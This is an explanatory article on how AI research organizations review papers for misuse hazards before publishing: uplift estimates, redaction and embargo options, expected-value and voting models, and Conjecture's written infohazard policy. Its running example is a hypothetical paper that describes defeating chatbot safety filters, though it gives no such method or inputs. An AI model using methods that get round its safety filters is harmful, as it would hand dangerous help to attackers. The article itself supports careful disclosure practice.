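# Pre-publication hazard review at AI research organizations

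## What pre-publication hazard review is

Pre-publication hazard review is a check that an organization makes before it releases research, to find out whether the contents could help someone cause serious harm. Some AI companies, research institutes, universities and government bodies review their AI research this way. Biologists and computer security researchers had similar practices earlier. "Publication" here includes preprints, blog posts and open-source code as well as journal articles, as it does in Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups.

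Pre-publication hazard review addresses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) brought the idea to AI research. Because the definition covers only true information, a hazard reviewer does not look for errors, and a paper on how to attack something may be harmless because its method fails.

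Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, sorted these hazards partly by who gains from them. Ready-to-run software (a product hazard) helps attackers with almost no skill. Detailed material such as code or a trained model (a data hazard) helps attackers who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers. A bare idea (an attention hazard) helps attackers who had not thought of it.

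### One paper, from trigger to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a team at an AI company studies safety filters, the programs that screen what users ask a chatbot and block requests for dangerous help. The team finds a general method that makes these filters easier to defeat, and it works against several companies' filters. The draft paper explains the method and includes a table of success rates, the code, and a collection of inputs that got through. The team wants others to build better filters, but people could also use the work to cause harm, which makes it dual-use research.

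The rule or event that sends a paper to review is called a trigger. At this company, the trigger is the question "Does the work weaken a safeguard?" on the form that every author fills in before submission. Elsewhere it might be a list of topics or a colleague's concern. Nobody reviews a paper that sets off no trigger, so a badly worded question can let hazardous papers skip review.

The next step is screening, in which one reviewer reads the form and the abstract and sorts the paper. One model is the university ethics board, which Ovadya and Whittlestone describe as exempting studies with minimal risk, expediting those with slightly more, and giving everything else a full review. The screener sends the filter paper to full review. Sending on a harmless paper (a false positive) would delay it by some weeks, but if the screener cleared a hazardous one (a false negative), probably nobody would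 look at it again.

Experts then estimate the uplift, meaning how much the paper would raise an attacker's chance of success compared with what is already available. They check whether similar methods are public, how much skill this one takes, and whether the filter makers could fix the weakness if warned. The code and working inputs will probably concern them more than the explanation, because an attacker can use them without understanding how they work.

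For the decision itself, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed an unusually full scheme. A committee meets for each restriction, with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert. They complete and sign a five-part template:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how large the harm is
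- whether redaction or vetted access would reduce it
- which level of disclosure they chose
- when, or on what condition, they will look again

A gap in the template counts against the restriction, so whoever wants to withhold material has to justify it. The members also sign an entry in a public log that records what kind of material was withheld and the date of the next review.

If the committee publishes the explanation and the success rates but withholds the code and the inputs, Navaie's scheme lets the authors or outsiders object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee lacked independence, or that the restriction is past its review date. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, then decides.

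Parts of this scheme fit the filter paper badly. Navaie's requirements get stricter the more other people will rely on a safety claim, but a paper about an attack may make no such claim. It could therefore land in a low tier, where a company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the subject is proprietary. If a log entry reveals that a company is withholding a working attack, attackers also learn that one exists, which is itself an attention hazard. Navaie holds that an organization can publish the existence and basic rationale of a restriction without defeating it. That seems right for most papers but doubtful for those whose surprising finding is that something can be done at all. Navaie tested the proposal's scoring rubric on eight published papers, but the trial did not cover the committee.

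In practice, review can be much more improvised. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that before release they consulted offices at their university, told Canadian government bodies about the threat, removed details from the manuscript, and began working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request access.

### Other checks on the same paper

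Before a large organization publishes a paper, it may put the paper through several other checks that are easy to mistake for hazard review.

Peer reviewers judge whether work is valid, new and significant. They would praise the filter paper because its method works, which is exactly what alarms a hazard reviewer. They also tend to see work late, sometimes after a preprint has appeared.

Ethics review is broader and covers consent, privacy, bias and social effects as well as misuse. Its best-known form, the institutional review board (IRB) at American universities, exists to protect the people researchers study. The filter team experimented on software, so an IRB might find nothing to examine, no matter how much harm the result could do to people outside the study.

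Government classification has the force of law, while a company's reviewers have only an employer's power over an author. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites two American statutes. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that bear on national security. Scher also describes a possible counterpart for AI, in which high-risk organizations would submit results to inspectors before publication under an international agreement to halt the most advanced development. The inspectors would check whether the work belongs to a forbidden kind of research. The filter paper might easily pass that test and still be very useful to an attacker.

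Testing a model before release concerns a running system. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public in September 2026. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards later or switch the model off, but it has no such control over a paper that thousands of people have downloaded.

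Commercial clearance is the hardest of these checks to tell apart from hazard review. It is a company's check that a paper gives away no trade secrets and does not harm the company's business or reputation. Its purpose is different from that of hazard review, since a paper can be valuable to a rival but useless to a criminal. But the remedies are the same (cut a passage, wait six months, do not publish), the same managers may have to approve them, and people would rather fill in one form than two.

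At Google, pre-publication review took on more purposes over time. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes a 2019 company statement that promised a review for potential abuse before Google made research available. A Reuters story published by Business Recorder, *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), described a standard check for trade secrets and an additional, new "sensitive topics" review that involved legal, policy and public relations staff. Google justified the new review on an internal page by citing projects that raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Because the review covers all four kinds of issue, an outsider who hears that it delayed a paper learns almost nothing about why.

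Reports about Google DeepMind leave the same uncertainty. In April 2025 the Financial Times described a six-month embargo there on "strategic" papers about generative AI, in a passage that Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces. The embargo sounds commercial, but Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, a summary of the same report, mentions that researchers said DeepMind had held back some papers in which Google's own models did worse and some that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding Google's poor results looks like an effort to protect its image, but the published accounts don't show whether DeepMind withheld the papers about OpenAI out of courtesy, legal caution or a real fear that somebody would exploit the weaknesses.

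Navaie proposes handling both concerns with a single four-level ladder: public release, redaction, controlled access, and delay. Navaie warns that without a proper procedure, the hazard exception could become a cover for "selective opacity". The ladder helps outsiders only if the logged rationale is the real reason.

### Between full publication and silence

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the release of research into choices about content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). They point out that researchers already make these choices. Few publish a complete running system, and many leave out the data or code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. A hazard reviewer therefore has many options short of refusing publication.

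| Option | What changes | In the case of the filter paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | Content: the emphasis and the examples | The paper opens with ways to strengthen filters and loses its passage on who might want to defeat them |
| Redaction | Content: specific details | The explanation stays, and the working inputs come out |
| Embargo | Timing: a fixed delay | Filter makers see the draft now, the public in three months |
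| Staged release | Content and timing together | The paper appears first, and the code follows once a check shows that filters have improved |
| Managed access | Distribution | Vetted researchers can ask for the code and the inputs |
| Withholding | All three | Nothing appears, at least until the next review date |

Hagendorff divides content more finely than the table does, into eight grades that run from an idea through pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), a detailed paper and training data to a ready-made product. Each step down that scale raises the skill an attacker needs, but also makes the result harder for honest researchers to check.

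Reframing deals mainly with attention hazards, and it can backfire. A paper that attracts less attention gives attackers fewer ideas, but it also gives defenders less reason to act. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of voice cloning, where telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number until there is loud public concern.

An embargo is useful only if people use the time to prepare. It is modelled on responsible disclosure in computer security, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker and allows time for repairs before telling anyone else. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, ask how much lead time a defence needs and whether a small number of central actors could put it in place. By both criteria, the filter paper is a good candidate for an embargo if a handful of companies run the filters.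 A method for faking video is a poor candidate because it exploits viewers rather than software, so no vendor can fix the weakness with a patch. The delay need not have a fixed length. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest reassessing the paper every two months, for example, or releasing it after some outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique.

Managed access requires someone to verify that the people requesting access are real researchers. Ovadya and Whittlestone reported in 2019 that the researchers releasing the work often did this themselves, by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". Withholding is vulnerable to what they call the defector problem, in which another group may publish anyway and gain an advantage. None of the six options does much about what they call the composition problem, in which two papers that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together, because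 a reviewer sees only one paper at a time.

### How the idea reached AI research

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early call for such review in AI in their report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford. In the summary, they urge the field to rethink its openness, "starting with pre-publication risk assessment in technical areas of special concern". In the body of the report, they are more tentative, asking whether some kinds of result, such as work on digital security, should go through an assessment to determine how open to be, or whether that would be premature.

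Brundage and colleagues also wrote that when AI researchers withheld results at that time, the reason was usually intellectual property. They warned against citing misuse as an excuse for restrictions motivated by competition, and they wanted anyone who adopted new restrictions to state the reasons publicly. Three years later, the Partnership on AI observed that companies with internal reviews rarely made the details public.

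The question became practical in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. The next month, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited members of the AI community to a dinner where they played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, complete with paper, code, training data and trained model. Leibowicz and colleagues report that permanent secrecy came to look unrealistic, because other laboratories might reach the same result within months or a few years, and that it made more sense to consider delaying publication.

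In a short survey afterwards, 20 researchers were split between openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted research, it should have common rules and not leave each organization to write its own. The organizers admitted the sample was unscientific, but it does show that people who had just spent an evening on the problem could still disagree about whether review was a good idea.

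The Partnership on AI's 2021 white paper followed two years of such meetings and made six recommendations. The third was that research leaders consider consequences earlier, including when a team first forms its ideas, through anything from a formal approval process to regular conversation. The paper's scope was wider than hazard review, since it covered accidents and other unintended effects as well as deliberate misuse, but its argument about timing also applies to hazard review.

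### Why the date of the review matters

In the six months before its draft existed, the filter team kept its code in a public repository. Many computer scientists do this, but Scher notes that the habit would have to change for work in high-risk categories. One member gave a talk at a workshop. Another, who works at a university where the company's reviewers have no authority, passed the working inputs to a student. By the time the committee met and voted to redact the inputs from the draft, more people had already seen them elsewhere.

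Ovadya and Whittlestone call this one-way movement the access ratchet because wider access to a technology is generally impossible to undo. Leaks also push toward wider access. Several participants in the 2019 exercise said that large AI developments are hard to keep quiet, and that leaks sometimes force an organization to decide about publication before it is ready.

Authors also have most reason to resent a late review. Their work is finished, and the Partnership on AI lists a rival publishing first while their paper waits among researchers' fears. A reviewer's concern is much easier to address at the start of a project. The filter team, for example, could have tested its method on a purpose-built filter instead of commercial ones and kept the repository private.

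Early reviewers know less, though. At the outset, nobody could say whether the filter method would work, let alone against several companies' products. Whittlestone and Ovadya favour assessment at the start of research, but concede that forecasting is hard because much of AI research develops general capabilities with many possible uses. An early check therefore cannot replace the later one, but it can settle where the code will be stored, who may talk about the work, and what result would send the project back to the reviewers before anyone writes a draft.

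## How a paper's hazard can be judged: criteria and decision models

Whether reviewers see a project early or late, they have to judge how much harm the finished paper would add and whether its benefits justify that harm. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this. Some give the reviewer a list of questions, some sort research into levels of danger, and a few produce a numerical score. The criteria overlap heavily. The hypothetical filter paper, which describes a general method for defeating chatbots' safety filters, is a good example for showing what a reviewer would need to know to apply them.

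### What a reviewer has to estimate

Severity is the size of the harm if somebody does misuse the work. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes a scheme for research on AI systems that deceive people. Under this scheme, severity depends on how bad the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it would fall mainly on people who are poorly able to protect themselves, such as children or people in crisis. The reviewer scores the worst case and ignores how likely it is. For the filter paper, severity depends almost entirely on what the filters block. The worst case is unpleasant if they block insults, but it could be an epidemic if they block instructions for making a pathogen.

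Uplift is harder to estimate, because a publication may help a great deal with one stage of an attack and hardly at all with the rest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which concerns AI models rather than papers, gathers estimates of how much recent models would help someone carry out a biological attack. The estimated help is large for finding information, substantial for design, and low and uncertain for the whole chain of steps. Reviewers who looked only at the help with finding information would overestimate the danger. The same applies to the filter paper, because an attacker who gets past a filter still needs a correct answer from the chatbot and the skill and materials to act on it.

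The reviewer also has to decide which attackers to consider. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A state intelligence service with its own researchers may gain little from the filter paper, and someone who can't follow it gains nothing. Who benefits also depends on what is published. Code and other ready-made material help the less skilled, a scientific insight matters most to experts who had nearly reached it, and a trained model matters most to anyone who cannot afford the computing power to train one. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attacker. During the 2019 debate about text generators, it was uncertain how much states would gain from published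 research, but there were also many less capable wrongdoers who might use it.

The more specific a paper's method is, the less work remains for an attacker. At one extreme the paper contains everything needed, and at the other the attacker must add a lot of money and know-how. A method that still works badly can be hazardous too, because later research may improve it. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that nobody could steer its text well enough to run a disinformation campaign, but later research soon began to remove that weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to. That is sensible when the next step is obvious, but a reviewer who looks far enough ahead can connect almost any paper to some harm.

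Withholding a result that others will find anyway only delays its spread, so the reviewer needs a rough estimate of how long the delay would last. Attackers might discover the result independently, get it from other attackers, or read it when another research group publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe would let the first two possibilities count in favour of publication, but not the third, because if every group reasons that another will publish soon, they all publish. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

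They also rule out the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, but this position is less convincing. Another group could still decide not to publish a future paper, whereas anyone can already download an existing method. Withholding a second description of that method protects few people unless the new description is much easier to follow.

Finally, the reviewer asks whether the organization could take the release back. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that once developers share a biological AI model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), some version will probably stay available for good. Users can also remove any built-in safeguards. Researchers cannot recall a published paper either, but they can keep control of the accompanying code by running it on their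 own server.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publication can make people safer as well as enable harm, and Shevlane and Dafoe built their framework to weigh the two effects. A paper helps defenders only if they don't already know what is in it, somebody works on a defence, an effective defence is possible, and that defence is practical to spread to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in other fields are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a stronger bunker.

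Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is more like the locks than the software. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick relied on people recognizing one another by voice, a useful habit that would be hard to change. Automatic detection is only a partial answer. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that the articles that got past a detector were harder to detect afterward, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is a risk, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases.

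The flaw described in the filter paper may or may not be fixable. The few companies that run the filters could change them centrally, but the method works against several products, so the flaw may lie in how all such filters work. In that case, there may be no known fix. The reviewers are unlikely to find out without showing the draft to the filter makers.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can use public posts to influence AI search engines, includes a short hazard assessment. The researchers give three reasons for publishing: companies already sell such manipulation, defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and without those measurements nobody could tell how serious the problem is. But they withhold their templates for generating content. The first reason rests on evidence they collected about the market, while the second is a judgement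 about their own paper, which they had an interest in publishing. An outside reviewer should check judgements of that kind.

A paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave all such benefits out of their analysis.

### Sorting research into levels

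Reviewers who can't quantify these criteria may still be able to say that one project is more dangerous than another. Several schemes from 2026 require only this comparison.

Starace and colleagues based their decision model on the biosafety levels of biological laboratories. A reviewer scores a project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: the four aspects of harm described above, plus the number of basic ethical principles that misuse could violate. The highest score sets the level, and the researchers' intentions do not count. At level 2, authors publish implementation details only in abstract form. At level 3, outsiders review the paper before publication, and the authors must publish defences alongside any new means of deception. At level 4, the authors redact critical details and release the work in stages or to a restricted audience.

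The scheme's creators tried it on eight published papers. One paper, by Betley and colleagues, scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. These scores average 2, but the rule puts the paper at level 3.

After the trial, the two scorers discovered that each had been settling borderline cases by a criterion missing from the scheme, which one described as "transferability" and the other as "probability of real-world harm". The scheme had deliberately left likelihood out of severity, and the scorers had brought it back without noticing. Starace and colleagues now allow likelihood as a tie-breaker, but it seems doubtful that anyone can judge a hazard for long without thinking about how likely it is.

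In biology, proposals often grade the parts of a release separately. Carter and Butchello describe four risk levels for AI tools and would fully and openly release only tools at the lowest level. They add that publishing code and training data but withholding the weights can still limit access if training the model is too expensive for most people.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) grades only data, using five levels based on how much the data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest level covers data from which a model could learn what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread faster, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains.

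Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed levels for restricting pathogen data have some experimental support. When developers left certain viral data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. The ranking of the levels is less well supported. It assumes that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than genetic sequences, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly is then worth more, so a rating can go out of date even if the data stay the same.

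*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise treats risk as dependent on context. It assigns risk tiers based on a tool's capability for misuse, its accessibility and the possible consequences, and describes the tiers as a heuristic, not a validated scoring system. A similar tool from the research organization RAND, summarized in ThinkTankWeekly (2026), scores how severe a biological modification would be and how much technical ability it would take to make, accounting for help from AI.

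Hazard levels can still leave reviewers with many cases to assess. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, an earlier index rated 13 of 57 leading tools red, meaning high concern, and another 15 amber, meaning they needed case-by-case assessment. Almost half of the tools thus needed attention, though the index covered only advanced ones, and the share among ordinary biology software would surely be lower. For some topics, an organization can presume a hazard without grading it, as the AI company Conjecture did with a written list.

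### Weighing benefit against expected harm

A danger level does not tell a reviewer whether a risky paper is worth publishing, because it contains no measure of benefit. The standard way to compare the two is expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. For a single kind of misuse:

value of publishing = B − (p × L)

B is the benefit of the paper, L is the loss if the misuse happens, and p is how much publication raises the probability of that misuse. p excludes the chance that the misuse would happen anyway, and it can be negative if the paper helps defenders more than attackers. Most of the criteria above are ways of estimating p.

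Suppose the filter paper has a benefit of 10 units, misuse would cause 100,000 units of harm, and publication raises the probability of misuse by 1 in 20,000. The expected harm is 100,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5, so publishing is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Withholding is worth 0, so the committee should publish.

Reviewers should also consider redaction. If a paper has a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 5, publishing it in full has a net value of 5. If removing the code and the working inputs eliminates 80% of the harm and 20% of the benefit, the benefit falls to 8 and the expected harm to 1, so the redacted paper has a net value of 7.

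The weak point is p, for which reviewers might reasonably propose any value from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over that range, the expected harm of the full paper goes from 0.5 to 50.

| Added probability | Expected harm of full paper | Value if published in full | Value if redacted | Value if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | **9.5** | 7.9 | 0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 5 | **7** | 0 |
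| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | −40 | −2 | **0** |

Each row has a different best option. Still, the calculation shows how precise the estimate has to be. With these figures, redaction is the best choice whenever p lies between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 2,500. Reviewers who disagree within that band can stop arguing, while reviewers who fall on either side of it have a real dispute. (How far actual reviewers disagree is a separate question, which later tests address.)

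The result also depends on how the committee combines the estimates. If three reviewers hold the three probabilities in the table and the committee weights them equally, the average is about 1 in 5,400, and the most worried reviewer contributes 90% of it. The expected harm is then 18.5, and full publication is worth −8.5. If the committee uses the middle estimate instead, full publication is worth 5. Redaction is the best option under both methods, at 4.3 and 7, which is a good argument for it, but this would not hold for all figures for benefit and loss.

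### Averaging the reviewers' scores

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggests a scoring method that peer reviewers could use without estimating probabilities. The method starts with a list of specific risks, each weighted by how dangerous its consequences would be. Each reviewer scores the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiplies the score by the weight, and adds up the results. The publisher then averages the reviewers' totals and compares the average with a fixed threshold. A paper above the threshold might face rejection, further review by outside experts, or stricter conditions for publication.

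In an invented example, averaging lets four reviewers outvote the only specialist. The threshold is 20, and the filter paper carries one serious risk with a weight of 10. Four reviewers think misuse unlikely and score it 1, for totals of 10 each. The fifth, the only one who has worked on filters, scores it 5, for a total of 50. The average is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, which is below the threshold, so the paper passes.

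A paper with seven trivial risks, each with a weight of 1 and a score of 3 from every reviewer, totals 21 and fails, so the result depends partly on how finely the risks were divided.

Another problem is the narrow scale, on which a score of 5 counts only five times as much as a score of 1. In the expected-value example, the reviewers' estimates differed by a factor of 100, and the most worried reviewer supplied 90% of the average. Here the specialist supplies 50 of the 90 points, which nearly doubles the average but does not stop the paper. The method also ignores benefits, so a trivial paper and a very valuable one face the same threshold.

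The Montreal AI Ethics Institute concedes that the procedure could wrongly label a model as low risk. It defends a targeted approach, arguing that there are too many AI papers for publishers to apply the strictest standards to all of them, and suggests that publishers track false positives and adjust the procedure accordingly. False negatives would be harder to track, because a publisher can re-examine the papers it flagged but would learn that it had passed a dangerous one only if somebody traced a misuse back to it. A simple improvement would be to let any single extreme score trigger a discussion without deciding the outcome.

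### When any one group can publish

The discussion so far has assumed that one committee decides for everyone. Often, though, several groups reach similar results at about the same time, and if one of them publishes, the others' caution is wasted. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse and modelled it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, every group wants what is best for the common good and makes its own estimate of the value of acting, with some random error. Although no group is biased towards acting, the most optimistic one determines what happens, and the more groups there are, the more it is likely to overestimate that value.

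If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly publishing a harmful result, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a hazardous result, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was preventing public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it did more harm than good.

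Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for groups with the same hazardous result to decide whether to publish it. The groups could share their evidence, but doing so may itself leak the hazardous information. Each group could instead set a higher threshold for publishing by estimating the result's value on the assumption that every other group has decided against publication. In one version of the model, a group acting alone should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two groups and 1 with four, measured in units of the typical error in an estimate. The groups could also hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how one would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would work because it leaves only one decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought",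 meaning that a group can disagree with the collective decision but should still follow it.

They also raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored their contemporaries. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction.

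The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further, arguing that many forces still hold people back, from social pressure to lawsuits. It holds that anyone who opposes an action should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule, but grants that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution. Since hazard review is supposed to look for specific harms, the post is a better argument against vague appeals to the curse than against review.

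*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a more useful test, which is whether society has later safeguards. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and Armstrong placed future AI in all three categories. A published paper has no equivalent of drug trials, unless defenders can act on it before attackers do.

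### When any one reviewer can block

Bostrom and colleagues note that the reverse problem arises when a project needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Suppose five reviewers each have a veto and each independently objects to 10% of harmless papers. The panel then blocks 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, of harmless papers. Armstrong concludes that people with a veto should raise their estimate of a project's benefit.

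The same arithmetic applies when a paper's highest score sets its hazard level. If a reviewer scores five dimensions and has an independent 10% chance of scoring each one too high, 41% of papers will have at least one inflated score, and that score will often set the level.

If the panel needs three objections out of five to block a paper, it blocks fewer than 1% of harmless papers but misses more of the dangerous ones. If each reviewer would recognize a dangerous paper 70% of the time, the panel misses 16% of dangerous papers under this rule, compared with about 0.2% when any one reviewer can veto a paper. Which rule is better depends on how common dangerous papers are and how much worse it is to release one than to block a harmless one.

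All of these percentages assume independence, meaning that a mistake by one group or reviewer doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. That is rarely true of people who trained in the same places and read the same papers. If the ten groups think exactly alike, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 65% to 10%. If they form two independent camps that each think alike, it is 19%. For the five reviewers, the figure falls from 41% to 10% if they always agree.

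However, adding reviewers gives less protection when their judgments are correlated. Five reviewers who think alike protect no better than one, and a vote among ten groups that share a mistaken belief only confirms it. A commenter on the blog post similarly argues that when people all take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement looks like a majority but is closer to a single opinion. An organization that wants a second reviewer to add protection should choose someone with a different background, and accept that this person will also raise more false alarms.

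### Objections to putting numbers on hazards

Critics can fairly question the basis for numerical hazard scores. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie argues that work on AI alignment, which tries to keep AI systems acting compatibly with human values, cannot copy such a target because it has no long record of past failures, no settled list of ways to fail, and no stable conditions. Navaie is discussing claims that a system is safe, but the chance that someone will misuse a particular paper is at least as hard to estimate.

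GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, an analysis of individuals or very small groups who might engineer a virus to start an epidemic, argues that numbers can show how uncertain the overall risk estimate is and which premises the experts disagree about. Two reviewers can both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 200,000 and the other means 1 in 2,000, and they will not discover the difference until they write the numbers down. GovAI recommends using numbers alongside qualitative judgement from national security experts.

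Rare catastrophes cause a different problem for expected value. Navaie points out that an average is the wrong measure when a few extreme losses outweigh everything else. Expected value does count extreme losses in proportion to their size and probability, but this means that the least certain input can control the result. In the filter example, raising the possible loss from 100,000 to 1,000,000 units raises the expected harm from 5 to 50, and no reviewer has good evidence for either figure. Levels based on the worst score avoid the multiplication, but they treat a remote disaster and a likely one alike.

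Numbers are also easy to adjust. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 100,000, an added probability of 1 in 8,000 counts against full publication and 1 in 12,000 counts in favour, and nobody could prove that an author who preferred the second figure was wrong. Verbal judgements are just as easy to adjust and leave less of a record for others to check. The committee can limit the problem by starting from the probability at which full publication breaks even, here 1 in 10,000, and asking each reviewer, before any discussion, whether the true figure is clearly below that, clearly above it, or too close to tell.

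## Written review policies at AI companies and independent institutes

An organization that reviews papers for hazards has to decide who judges them, which papers the reviewers see, and what happens when an author disagrees. Companies rarely publish such rules, but two small organizations have done so, the startup Conjecture and the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both worried more about speeding up AI than about criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are far larger, have published rules for redacting the safety reports on their models. These are the closest published equivalent to a big company's rules for research papers.

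### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the company's internal document word for word, except for a section on information security. Conjecture worked on AI alignment and expected some of this work to reveal ways to make AI more capable.

Conjecture's policy covers only information that could hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Staff should presume that code, techniques or specific theories for training neural networks faster are hazardous. They should also hide that Conjecture has used, or is interested in, a published technique for faster training. This information is an attention hazard because others could learn from it which of many published ideas is worth trying.

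This trigger is narrow enough that the hypothetical filter paper would not set it off, because defeating a chatbot's safety filters does not help anyone train a network faster. Conjecture also excluded reputational hazards and said it should extend the policy explicitly if it later wanted to hide other kinds of information.

A new project begins with a conversation between the project leader and an "appointed infohazard coordinator", who was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. They discuss what information the project covers, where it already exists, who knows about it and who should. Then they choose a level:

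- **Secret:** staff may share the information only with named individuals.
- **Private:** they may share it only with particular groups, such as Conjecture itself or another alignment laboratory.
- **Public:** they may share it with anyone.

Where possible, they assign one level to a whole project or code repository, because a single secret is easier to keep track of than many.

Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as secret. Navaie's scheme instead puts the burden of proof on those who want secrecy.

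Each secret project has an access document that lists everyone who knows about the project, inside or outside the company, and any details the members have agreed in writing to share more widely. To add somebody, a member first talks to the project leader and then tells the other members, who can object. The coordinator has the final word on objections. The coordinator can also veto an addition that every member supports, but should do so only if they have private information about why adding that person would be a bad idea.

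Under Conjecture's policy, publication is separate from the veto over who may learn a secret. A secret project can become private if every member and the coordinator agree. It can then become public if every member agrees again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. When Conjecture released the policy, it named four possible outsiders as examples, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but it was still approaching candidates and had not confirmed anyone.

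A single member can block publication, and the policy offers no way to overrule that person. When two organizations share a project, they should agree on someone to settle such disputes. Everyone who joins a project gains a veto, so a project becomes harder to release as it grows. One reader noticed this effect in the step from secret to private and suggested an approval requirement that grows more slowly than the group. Another worried that a busy coordinator would slow everything down, because researchers would put off asking to bring in colleagues who could help.

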